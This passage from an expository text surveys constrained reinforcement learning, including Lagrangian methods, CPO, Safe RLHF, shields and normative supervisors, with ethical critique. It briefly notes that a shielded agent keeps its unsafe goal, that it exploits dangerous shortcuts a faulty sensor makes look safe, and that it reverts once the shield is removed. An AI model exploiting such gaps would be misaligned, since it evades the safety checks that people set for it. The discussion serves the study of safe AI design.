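No fixed penalty leads reliably to the coin toss. Below 60 the agent always takes the fast route, and above 60 it always takes the slow one. At exactly 60, a fair coin scores no better than any other mixture of the two. The limit is also less sensitive to changes in reward. When an impatient customer raised the reward on the fast route to 20, the agent with a penalty of 100 went back to taking that route every time, but an agent under the limit would still take it only half the time.

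### Solving it as a linear programme

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can find the best policy directly. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies x(s,a) with which the agent takes action a in state s. Expected cost, like expected return, is a simple sum over them, so the problem becomes

maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) subject to Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d

with every x(s,a) at least zero. The numbers must also describe something an agent could actually do. If ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, then for every state

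Σₐ x(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

This means that the agent acts in a state exactly as often as it starts there or arrives there, after discounting. The objective and constraints are linear in x, so standard software can solve the problem efficiently when there are not too many states. In the resulting policy, the probability of action a in state s is x(s,a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in that state.

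For the delivery vehicle, the three unknowns are the probabilities of taking each route. The programme maximises 10x₁ + 6x₂ + 4x₃ subject to 0.10x₁ + 0.05x₂ ≤ 0.05 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. The solution is x₁ = ½, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = ½.

If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints. With n states and one limit on expected harm, there are n + 1 constraints. That allows one action in each state plus one extra action, so the agent never needs to randomise in more than one state.

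Any scaling of x must also be applied to the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues multiply x by 1 − γ so that its values sum to 1, but they do not rescale the limit. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.05, a programme written this way would allow a discounted cost of up to 5 instead of 0.05.

### The Lagrangian method

In large problems, or when the agent has to learn by experience, the linear programme is out of reach. Most algorithms instead use a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price per unit of cost that changes during training. They combine the two aims in one expression:

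L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For any given λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. The algorithm improves the policy for the current price, measures the policy's expected cost, and adjusts the price with a step size α:

λ ← max{0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)}

It then repeats the cycle. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it.

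In the three-route example, with λ starting at 0 and α = 20, each round changes λ by 20 × 0.05 = 1. For the first sixty rounds, the vehicle takes the fast route and breaks the limit each time. After that, λ hovers around 60, and the vehicle switches between always taking the fast route and always taking the slow one. Averaged over many rounds, this matches the coin toss between the two routes, but a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets one that always takes the same route, with either twice the permitted harm or a reward of only 4.

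The right price also shows how much reward the operator would gain by loosening the limit. At a price of λ, the highest value of L is max{10 − 0.1λ, 6 − 0.05λ, 4} + 0.05λ. This is 10 when λ is 0 and 9 when λ is 100, and its minimum is 7, at λ = 60. As duality theory predicts, this minimum equals the reward of the best constrained policy. The price of 60 means loosening the limit by 0.01 would earn the operator another 0.6 per trip.

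### Breaking the limit during training

A Lagrangian learner raises the penalty on harm only after it has caused too much. This delay matters little in a simulator, but a lot if the agent learns on real streets. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to keep the agent close to its harm limit throughout training.

The algorithm changes the policy in small steps. At each step it runs the current policy, collects episodes, and estimates how any nearby policy would change both the return and the expected harm. A policy is nearby if its action probabilities diverge from the current policy's by at most δ on average. Among the nearby policies whose estimated harm stays within the limit, the algorithm picks the one with the highest estimated return. It recomputes the weight given to harm from scratch at every step, so the weight does not lag behind changes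 in the policy. If a bad estimate has carried the agent over the limit and no nearby policy would bring it back, the algorithm ignores reward for that step and only reduces harm.

The estimates are reliable only close to the current policy, and Achiam and colleagues prove how far one step can go wrong:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, that can result from switching to the new policy for one action. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε at 0.01, the bound allows an excess of 14, which is far too large to enforce a limit of 0.05. The guarantee is therefore weak for agents with long horizons, and the argument for using the algorithm depends on its performance in practice.

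Achiam and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots, which earned rewards for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. The algorithm brought expected cost to the limit almost immediately and kept it there. A Lagrangian learner usually met the limit eventually but exceeded it earlier in training. When it trained a four-legged robot, costs stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and costs rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In the simplest tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented these violations but could greatly reduce the reward. Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

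Neither method protects people while the agent is learning what is dangerous. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that CMDP algorithms for large continuous problems generally ensure safety only once training has converged. Their algorithm samples many models of the environment that fit the data so far, and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly stricter limit in all of them. As data accumulate, the models differ less, so the agent can act less cautiously. Under stated assumptions, with high probability, the policy meets the original limit in every training episode.

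Those assumptions are demanding, because the designer must know how wrong the initial model can be and must already have at least one policy that is safe under every model within that margin. The delivery vehicle could start with the slow route only if somebody already knew it was safe. The guarantee also covers only expected cost, so a policy that satisfies it may still injure someone on a particular trip.

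### Does a coin toss respect a moral limit?

The coin toss and the middle route each injure 50 people per 1,000 deliveries on average. If both policies expose the same pedestrians, each pedestrian's risk before the toss is the same under either policy. Someone who cares only about total harm, or about each person's risk in advance, has no reason to prefer the middle route, and the coin toss earns more.

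But once the coin has come up heads, the vehicle knowingly takes a route with a 0.10 chance of injury. If that is too much risk to impose on a pedestrian, choosing the route by coin toss does not make it acceptable. The problem is clearer when the harm is certain. Suppose an action kills one person and earns a large reward, and the limit is 0.05 expected deaths. The best policy may then be to roll a twenty-sided die and kill whenever it shows a 1. In Nozick's case, the agent would kill B one time in twenty, whereas a side constraint forbids the killing whatever the die shows.

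After the coin lands heads, the vehicle can still avoid the more dangerous route, because the result is known and a safe route is available. A driver on a road that is dangerous on random, unpredictable days cannot tell when to avoid it. This difference answers defenders of the coin, who can argue that all driving involves chance and that a pedestrian has no reason to care whether the danger comes from the road or from a coin. Tossing the coin therefore keeps average injuries under a cap, such as a regulator might set for a whole fleet, without limiting what the vehicle may do to anyone on a given trip.

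A designer who rejects randomisation can require the agent to always take the same route. The best permitted choice is then the middle route, which gives the operator 1 less per trip than the coin. In large problems this requirement makes the search much harder, because the linear programme no longer applies without changes. A Lagrangian learner would not find the middle route either, since no value of the multiplier makes it the best choice.

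### Plans that break their own limit

Suppose half of all deliveries are urgent and only those benefit from the fast route. The vehicle plans to take the fast route for urgent deliveries and the slow route for the rest. Before the type of delivery is known, the plan's expected harm is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, which meets the limit. When an urgent delivery arrives, the expected harm from that point on is 0.10, twice the limit. If the vehicle then recalculated with the same limit, it would abandon its plan and toss a coin to choose the route.

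This cannot happen in an ordinary MDP, where the Bellman equation guarantees that a plan that is best at the start is still best in every state it leads to. Moshe Haviv showed in 1996 that constrained problems lack this property. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) retells his example, in which an agent may spend at most 0.125 of its time in bad states. With probability 0.5, the agent enters a region where it gets no reward and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state y and chooses between a cautious option with a reward of 10 per step and a bolder one with a reward of 20 per step, which puts it in bad states 0.1 of the time.

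At y, the bolder option's expected harm of 0.1 is below the limit of 0.125. Measured from the start, however, choosing it brings the average harm to 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, which is over the limit. The agent must therefore reject it because of a bad outcome that can no longer happen once the agent has reached y.

Averaging can also make the limit too loose. In another example, Chong and colleagues imagine someone who wants to keep the frequency of being broke below 0.3 and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is less than one in eleven, the best plan is to squander any winnings, because doing so after such an unlikely event hardly affects the average. This is alarming when the harm falls on others. If an emergency occurs on one trip in a hundred, a limit of 0.05 allows the vehicle to respond with a manoeuvre that is certain to injure someone, because that adds only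 0.01 to the expected harm.

Chong and colleagues prove that the original plan stays optimal if the limit is adjusted along the way for how much of it the other branches use. At y, the remaining limit is 0.05, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. In the delivery example, the limit rises to 0.10 once an urgent case arrives. This makes the mathematics consistent, but the pedestrian in front of the urgent vehicle gains nothing from the safety of the routine trips, so Nozick's point about separate lives applies here too.

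Haviv preferred to require that the limit hold on every possible path. That rules out squandering the lottery money, but it makes his own example impossible to solve, because the unlucky region exceeds the limit whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to consequences that the agent's decisions affect. The agent at y would then have to keep its own choice below 0.125, and could take the bolder option. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) replaces the expectation in Haviv's example with a measure of risk that remains consistent as events unfold.

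### Limits for every episode

A limit on average harm, E[C] ≤ d, allows harmless episodes to offset harmful ones. A stricter limit requires C ≤ d in every episode, apart from events with probability zero. Limits on the probability of a bad episode, or on the average harm in the worst episodes, fall between these two in strictness. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a success rate of 0.99 may not be good enough.

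Their method adds the remaining harm budget to the state. The budget z starts at d, and each step subtracts the cost just incurred:

z ← (z − c)/γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for harm. While z is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z falls below zero, it receives a heavy penalty at every remaining step. Because the state now includes the budget, the Bellman equation holds again and any standard learning algorithm will work. The agent can also become more careful as the budget runs down. An ordinary CMDP policy cannot do this, because it looks only at the present situation and ignores how much harm the agent has already done. A policy trained with a range of starting budgets can also follow a new limit without retraining.

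The penalty is infinite in theory but must be finite in practice, so Sootla and colleagues solve the problem only approximately, though the approximation improves as the penalty grows. Dividing by γ_c is another weakness, because it makes the remaining budget grow over time. With γ_c = 0.99, an unspent budget of 0.05 exceeds 1 by step 299, which is enough to allow an injury. Once the budget is gone, every action brings the same penalty, so the agent has no incentive to avoid further harm.

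For the delivery vehicle, a single injury exceeds a budget of 0.05, so it can take only the slow route. If every real route carried some risk, the vehicle could not drive at all. Such limits suit costs that the agent controls, like its speed or grip force, better than accidents that it can only make less likely. They also don't prevent violations while the agent is learning, though *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that varying the starting budget during training can reduce these violations.

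A budget implies that the agent may use up whatever remains, which is a strange way to think about some kinds of harm. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz et al., 2026) proposes that each violation should instead shorten the agent's future. The method multiplies the current reward and all later ones by a factor such as exp(−kc), where c is the size of the violation. With k = 0.69, a violation of size 1 halves these rewards. A second violation of that size halves the remaining rewards again, so the agent always has some reward left to lose, unlike an agent that has exhausted its budget. The average of this factor, measured at a random time, acts as a survival probability, and the designer can require it to stay above a chosen level.

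However, survival and total harm are different measures. If one episode in a hundred goes wrong, it can lower average survival by at most 0.01, no matter how much damage it does. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the two measures agree when accumulated violations follow an exponential distribution, but that in general survival can stay the same while expected harm grows without limit. They also say that their method gives no hard guarantee about any single action. In their main test, a simulated human body with 90 muscles learned to walk within limits on joint and muscle strain. Its gait was as realistic as the one produced by a specialised earlier method, and it reached its most realistic gait after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the earlier method.

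### Cost limits inside a learned model

A planning agent can check whether a plan stays within its limit before acting if its model predicts costs. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained the third version of Dreamer to predict both costs and rewards.

One variant plans afresh at every step. It simulates many short sequences of actions and predicts the reward and harm of each. If too few meet the limit on harm, it keeps the least harmful sequences. Otherwise, it keeps the highest-reward sequences that meet the limit. It then generates new sequences similar to those it kept, repeats the process several times and carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. Another variant, which reacts faster, uses a Lagrange multiplier to train a policy on simulated episodes of 15 steps.

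Huang and colleagues tested the system on five navigation tasks, with five runs per task, in which simulated robots had to avoid obstacles using only camera images. The faster variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent that also combined a learned model with a multiplier, and its costs were 94.3 per cent lower. A robot could keep its cost at zero in every task by standing still, yet earlier algorithms often failed to reach zero even when the cost limit was set to zero.

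The result depends on the model. Costs were harder to reduce when the researchers weakened the part of the model that reconstructs what the robot sees, or changed the size of the model's internal state. To check the limit, the planning variant estimates an episode's total cost by multiplying the average predicted cost over its short plan by the episode's length, which misses any harm that begins after the plan ends. The search also favours plans whose danger the model underestimates, just as it favours plans whose reward the model overestimates.

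### Language models

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. Choosing between responses is hard when the more helpful one is also the more harmful, as when a user asks how to become a serial killer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated this as a constrained problem in *Safe RLHF* and, as far as they knew, were the first to do so.

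Annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed more often on these separate questions (69.0 per cent for helpfulness and 66.5 per cent for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7 per cent). The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model. The safety labels and rankings were used to train a cost model, which gives unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The language model then learned to maximise reward minus a cost penalty, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier that rose or fell with the model's recent average cost.

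The researchers wanted every response to have a cost, or harm score, of zero or less. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead. Safe responses have negative costs, so they can offset unsafe ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which meets a limit of zero. If negative costs counted as zero, the average would be 0.5, which exceeds the limit.

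Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. From the second round onwards, they added prompts that researchers had devised to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent, and human judges also found the final model much more helpful. These improvements reflect the new prompts and labels as well as the constrained training. A comparison with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence for the multiplier itself. Very low and very high penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and penalties of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the multiplier, according to GPT-4's ratings. However, the seven values were widely spaced, and a penalty between them might have done better.

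The limit applies to the cost model's estimate of harm, which is sometimes wrong. In the second and third rounds, the cost model misjudged whether a response was safe for about 15 per cent of test responses. The study covered only single exchanges, so it offers no evidence about harm that builds up over a conversation.

Later work has focused on what the limit guarantees. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) returns to judging each response separately, counting it as safe only if its cost is zero or less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF provides no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the limit on average cost, and replaces that limit with one that must hold with high probability. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of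 costs.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that accept images. It keeps Safe RLHF's training procedure, which alternates between updating the language model and updating the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_c

Here J_c is positive when the model exceeds its limit. The multiplier can never reach zero, but it changes more slowly as it gets smaller. A model that has stayed within its limit for a long time could therefore exceed it for a while before the multiplier grows large enough to have much effect.

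*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes enforcing the limit with a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier. Fixed penalties did badly in the robot experiments, but one can work if it applies only to the excess over the limit. In the three-route example, if the penalty is zero up to an expected harm of 0.05 and more than 60 per expected injury beyond that, the coin toss becomes the vehicle's best policy, and the designer no longer has to find the exact penalty.

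*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response.

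## Rules that forbid actions

A limit on expected harm lets the delivery vehicle take the fast route on half its trips, because the safe trips offset the dangerous ones. A rule such as "never take the fast route" applies to each trip separately, so the vehicle cannot satisfy it by choosing routes at random. The designer no longer has to decide how much harm is acceptable, but must state the rule precisely enough for a program to check it.

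### Writing a rule in logic

Suppose a care home wants its robot never to enter a private room without consent. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for describing sequences of events. It adds operators such as G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until) to ordinary logic. In LTL, the rule is

G ¬enter ∨ (¬enter U consent)

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Either the robot never enters, or it stays out until the resident consents. If residents can withdraw their consent, the designer adds that the same condition applies again after every withdrawal.

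Software can translate such a formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and tracks whether the robot has complied. The table gives the automaton's next state after each event.

| Present state | Resident consents | Resident withdraws consent | Robot enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent | Consent | No consent | Violation |
| Consent | Consent | No consent | Consent |
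| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The automaton also keeps track of what the resident said earlier, which determines whether the robot may enter. The designer therefore adds the automaton's state to the agent's state to preserve the Markov property.

A rule that forbids an action is a safety rule, meaning that any breach occurs after a finite number of steps and nothing later can undo it. "Eventually help anyone who has fallen" becomes a safety rule only if it has a deadline, because without one, a robot that has not helped yet could still do so.

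Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has an operator O for "it ought to be that". The robot's rule is O(¬enter), and an action is permitted when there is no obligation to avoid it. The logic can express both that the robot ought to stay out and that it has gone in. The robot may then have a further duty, such as leaving at once. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. The automaton above treats a robot that leaves at once exactly like one that stays for an hour. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) argues that LTL cannot properly express duties that depend on a violation. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) handles such duties with a variant of LTL, attaching penalties to violations and training the agent to minimise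 the penalties.

### How a shield works

A shield blocks or replaces actions that would break a formal rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield in advance from a rough model of the environment and an automaton that encodes the rule. The model lists the possible outcomes of each action but doesn't need to include their probabilities.

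The method treats the problem as a game in which the environment moves and the agent responds. It starts with all the states in which the agent has not broken the rule. It then removes any state where the environment can make a move that leaves the agent with no action that leads back into the set. Each removal may mean that other states must also be removed, so the method repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining states are the winning region, from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in this region.

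Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the tank may hold 99 litres three seconds later, which is still safe. Opening it at 94 litres could bring the tank to 100, so the shield keeps the valve closed above 93. This limit comes from solving a game with 602 states and is not written into the rule.

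A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards and substitute a safe action if necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action would create a chance of violation that no later choice could remove.

In the delivery vehicle example, a shield that enforces "never injure anyone" blocks the fast and middle routes and leaves the slow one. It would block them even if the chance of injury were one in a million. A shield that enforces "never take the fast route" blocks only that route, so the vehicle takes the middle one and still injures people. A rule that forbids specific actions prevents harm only if the designer knows which actions cause it.

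In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. With a shield it never crashed, whereas an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Robots in two grid worlds learned faster with shields. In one of them, an unshielded robot that received large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest score. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing performance. Computing a shield took two seconds or less in the experiments for which the paper gives a time.

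### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the rough model covers everything that can happen. If the tank's valve sometimes lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 can cause an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues count any event outside the model as a win for the agent, since no strategy could cover events that nobody described. After such an event, their shield therefore permits every action. A designer who wants the vehicle to stop in an unforeseen situation must add that response separately.

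The shield also needs correct information. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen images, but the researchers read the shield's inputs, such as the oxygen level, directly from the simulator. A robot in a care home has no simulator to read from and would have to infer from cameras and microphones whether a resident had consented.

### When every action breaks a rule

Sometimes an agent has no permitted action left. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues designed a system that looks for the least bad violation in such cases. They tested it on a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts. Eating a ghost is worth 200 points at certain times, so the ban lowers the maximum score from 2,170 to 1,370.

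The agent's program knows where the characters are and can choose among four directions or stopping, but none of its actions is called "eating". The designer therefore writes rules about what counts as what. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and at most one cell from the square to the north. At every step, a theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid and removes them, and the trained policy picks the best of the rest. If nothing is left, the supervisor gives each possible action a score:

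score = norms complied with − norms violated

It then chooses the action with the highest score. The score gives every norm the same weight. Suppose norms forbid hitting a pedestrian, crossing a solid line and mounting the kerb, and a vehicle can avoid a pedestrian only by doing the last two. Hitting the pedestrian obeys two norms and breaks one, for a score of 2 − 1 = 1, while swerving scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the vehicle hits the pedestrian.

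The prover uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. The care home can forbid entry in general, permit it with consent and let a medical emergency override both. Its managers can change these rules while the robot is running, because the supervisor reapplies them at each step. They can also trace how the supervisor reached a conclusion.

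### Building the rule into the plan

A planner can take a rule into account from the start instead of having another program correct its choices. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), pose the problem as

maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

where ρ is a test that a policy either passes or fails. They propose three tests, each a simplified version of a moral theory, and add them to the linear programme for an MDP. The drop in value that results from passing the test is what they call the price of morality. In the three-route example, banning any risk of injury reduces the expected return from 10 to 4, a price of 6.

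Svegliato and colleagues measured the price on three simulated journeys across a city, where reward depended on travel time.

| Moral theory | Test of a policy | Setting | Loss of value on the three journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | It never enters a forbidden state | No speeding | 15–20% |
| | | Also below the speed limit among many pedestrians | 21–28% |
| Prima facie duties | Expected penalties for neglected duties stay within a tolerance | Tolerance of 3 | 16–24% |
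| | | Tolerance of 9 | 7–19% |
| Virtue ethics | It takes only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state | Cautious driving | 21–28% |
| | | Also avoids highways and crowded places | 30–94% |

The stricter version of divine command theory and the cautious version of virtue ethics reduced performance by exactly the same amount on every journey. The theories differ on what makes an act right, but the reductions matched because the developer had listed much the same driving speeds under both.

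The researchers also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a set of moral requirements twice, once with the duties framework and once by changing the reward function. Speeding in light traffic, or driving at the speed limit in heavy traffic, could happen at most once per journey on average, and speeding in heavy traffic was never allowed. Every policy made with the framework met the requirements and was otherwise optimal, while most of those made by changing the reward function were too slow or broke the requirements. The framework also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45. These results are encouraging, but seven people is a small sample, and a requirement about averages suits a framework that limits expected penalties. Because the framework is a form of constrained MDP, the study supports separating ethics from reward more than it supports outright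 bans.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism, which can state that an agent ought to see to it that something holds. The content of the obligation is a statement about probability, such as

P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal)

This requires the robot to reach its goal without first entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85. In this logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever results from acting optimally, so every obligation assumes some ethical reward that the agent would maximise. Makarova and Abbas never write that reward down, and they acknowledge a circularity, because deciding which courses of events deserve a high reward may itself require a logical rule.

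Their algorithm modifies policy improvement, a standard method that repeatedly switches to actions with a higher expected return. It starts with a policy that meets the obligation and calculates x(s), the probability of fulfilling it from each state s. For each action a, it then calculates

Y(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) x(s′)

This is the chance of fulfilling the obligation if the agent takes a once and then follows its current policy. The algorithm discards actions for which Y is below the required probability and chooses the best of the rest. (Where fulfilment is already impossible, it considers every action.)

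Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that, without random exploration, the algorithm ends with a policy that meets the obligation and that no single permitted change of action can improve. The proof has a gap, because the obligation concerns the starting state but the algorithm tests each state separately. Suppose the required probability is 0.5, and the agent moves from the start to either a dead end or a state where success is certain, with equal probability. The overall chance of success is 0.5, as required. In the second state, an action with a higher reward but a success chance of 0.5 passes the test, yet switching to it lowers the overall chance to 0.25.

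The algorithm was tested on two problems, with four and six states, that were small enough to check every policy. It found the best permitted policy for both obligations in the smaller problem, but got stuck on worse policies in the larger one, where for one obligation it reached a value of only 26.03 out of a possible 78.71. Trying random actions helped, but under the hazard rule above, even the best setting reached the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs.

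### Learning which reasons matter

All these methods need someone to write the rules in advance. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, proposes that an agent learn the rules from corrections. Its example is a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge, where it might push people into the river or come across someone drowning.

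The robot's reasoning unit contains default rules that link facts to obligations. "Someone is in the water" leads to a duty to rescue them, and "someone is on the bridge" leads to a duty not to push them off. When the robot ignores a drowning person, a moral judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and the robot adds the corresponding rule. Further corrections teach it which duty comes first when it cannot fulfil both. A shield can then enforce the duty not to push by blocking actions that would violate it. Blocking alone cannot produce the sequence of actions needed for a rescue, so a separately trained neural network carries it out.

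Dargasz built a prototype and reports promising first tests, in which the robot learned its duties and acted on them. The moral judge in these tests was a program that applied fixed rules, so the tests don't show how the robot would learn from people who disagree or make mistakes. The robot's behavior also depends heavily on the priorities it learns. Dargasz considers a robot that ranks rescue first and pushes one person off the bridge to save another, and suggests that its reasoning is arguably sound. Nozick would regard this push as an act that a side constraint forbids.

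### Three hard cases

Suppose the care home adds a second rule: the robot must go at once to anyone who has fallen. A resident then collapses behind a closed door and cannot consent to the robot entering. The designer of a shield would discover this conflict before the robot entered service, because the starting state would lie outside the winning region, but could not produce a shield until someone changed the rules. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise developers to reconsider it, while Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms for later work. The normative supervisor would always choose an action, but unless the designer had ranked the norms, entering and staying out would each break one and score 0. Dargasz's robot could learn a priority from feedback, though perhaps only after it had failed to help someone who had fallen. The designer would do best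 to add an exception for emergencies to the rules, but would have to foresee those emergencies.

When a breach lies many steps ahead, shields have an advantage over rewards. The winning region involves no discount factor, so a violation 500 steps away rules out an action as firmly as an immediate one. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. The normative supervisor checks only the next action, so Pac-Man could make a series of permitted moves into a passage where every remaining move counts as eating a ghost. In a "vegetarian" version of the game, which allowed him to eat only one kind of ghost, Neufeld and colleagues achieved full compliance only after studying the recorded violations and adding norms to prevent them. A shield could protect the operator's licence only if its model described how an injury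 leads to the licence being lost a year later, and a model that allows for everything that might happen in a year may leave hardly any action that is certain to be safe.

The third difficulty is that no sensor detects consent. A designer can specify that a spoken "yes" counts as consent, but a confused or frightened resident may say yes without meaning it. The robot would then comply with the formal rule while entering without real consent. Even when the definition is right, the detector makes mistakes. If it mistakes 1 per cent of refusals for consent, the robot will enter about 10 rooms for every 1,000 refusals, and the shield will register no violation. Treating doubtful answers as refusals reduces these errors but keeps the robot out of some rooms where it would be welcome. A rule may also omit something. Svegliato and colleagues mention a car whose ethical framework covers pedestrians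 but not wildlife, and recommend that its manual warn the owner of this.

### Does the agent need to share the aim?

A common objection is that a shield changes an agent's actions but not its goal. An agent rewarded only for deliveries will go back to the fast route as soon as someone removes the shield. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' training methods credits the agent's unsafe choice with the reward from the safe action that replaced it, so the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe choice. The agent also picks the highest-reward action that the shield allows, so if a faulty sensor makes a dangerous shortcut look safe, the agent will tend to find it.

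Defenders of shields can reply that a side constraint applies to conduct, whatever the agent's goal. A courier who wants to speed but never does endangers nobody. Neufeld and colleagues accept that their supervisor makes an amoral agent behave as a moral one might in certain situations, without making it moral. Separating the rule from the agent's goal also has a practical benefit. *Follow the STARs*, a 2025 paper on shields for trained policies, notes that methods that build a rule into training must compute a new policy whenever the rule changes, while a shield treats the existing policy as a black box.

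A designer can also use the rule in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) has the supervisor decide when to punish the agent, and reports that the method works whatever the size of the punishment. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) adds a count of violations so that agents can learn from a wider range of norms. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), agents of this kind learn separate estimates of expected reward and expected violations. They first select the actions with the fewest expected violations and then use reward to choose among those.

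Such an agent no longer depends entirely on an outside program to keep the rule, but it now treats keeping the rule as a goal. It will commit one violation now to avoid two later, as it would with a penalty on its own killings in Nozick's case. Training also doesn't guarantee that the finished policy never takes forbidden actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield running even when the agent has learned from punishments.

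## Trade-offs between task reward and ethical aims

A limit or a ban fixes in advance how much harm the agent may do. A designer who has not decided how much harm to allow may prefer to see how well each policy performs the task and how much harm it causes. Multi-objective reinforcement learning allows this by using a vector reward, a list of numbers with one for each objective. The expected return is then also a list, so someone has to decide which list is best.

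### The Pareto front and linear weights

For the delivery vehicle, the first component is the delivery reward and the second is −1 for each injury. The expected returns are (10, −0.10) for the fast route, (6, −0.05) for the middle route and (4, 0) for the slow one.

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. All three routes are on it because every increase in reward comes with a higher chance of injury. A fourth route with a reward of 5 and a 0.08 chance of injury would not be, since the middle route has a higher reward and a lower chance of injury. The front excludes dominated policies but doesn't rank the ones that remain.

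The simplest way to choose is a linear weighting, which multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results. With a weight of 1 on deliveries and w on harm, the fast, middle and slow routes score 10 − 0.10w, 6 − 0.05w and 4. The middle route beats the slow one only if w is below 40, and beats the fast one only if w is above 80. No weight does both, which is why no fixed penalty per injury made the middle route best.

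A linear weighting selects only policies on the convex hull, the outer edge of a graph of reward against harm. A straight line from the slow route to the fast one passes through a reward of 7 at a harm of 0.05. The middle route earns only 6 at that harm, which puts it below the line, so no weight selects it. If it earned 8, it would lie above the line, and any weight between 40 and 80 would select it. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a review of the field from an ethical perspective, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon show the same effect for a self-driving car that balances speed against comfort.

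If the vehicle may randomise, the middle route is no longer on the Pareto front, because the coin toss earns more reward for the same expected harm. A designer who objects to the coin toss needs a rule other than weighting reward against expected harm.

### Thresholds and strict priorities

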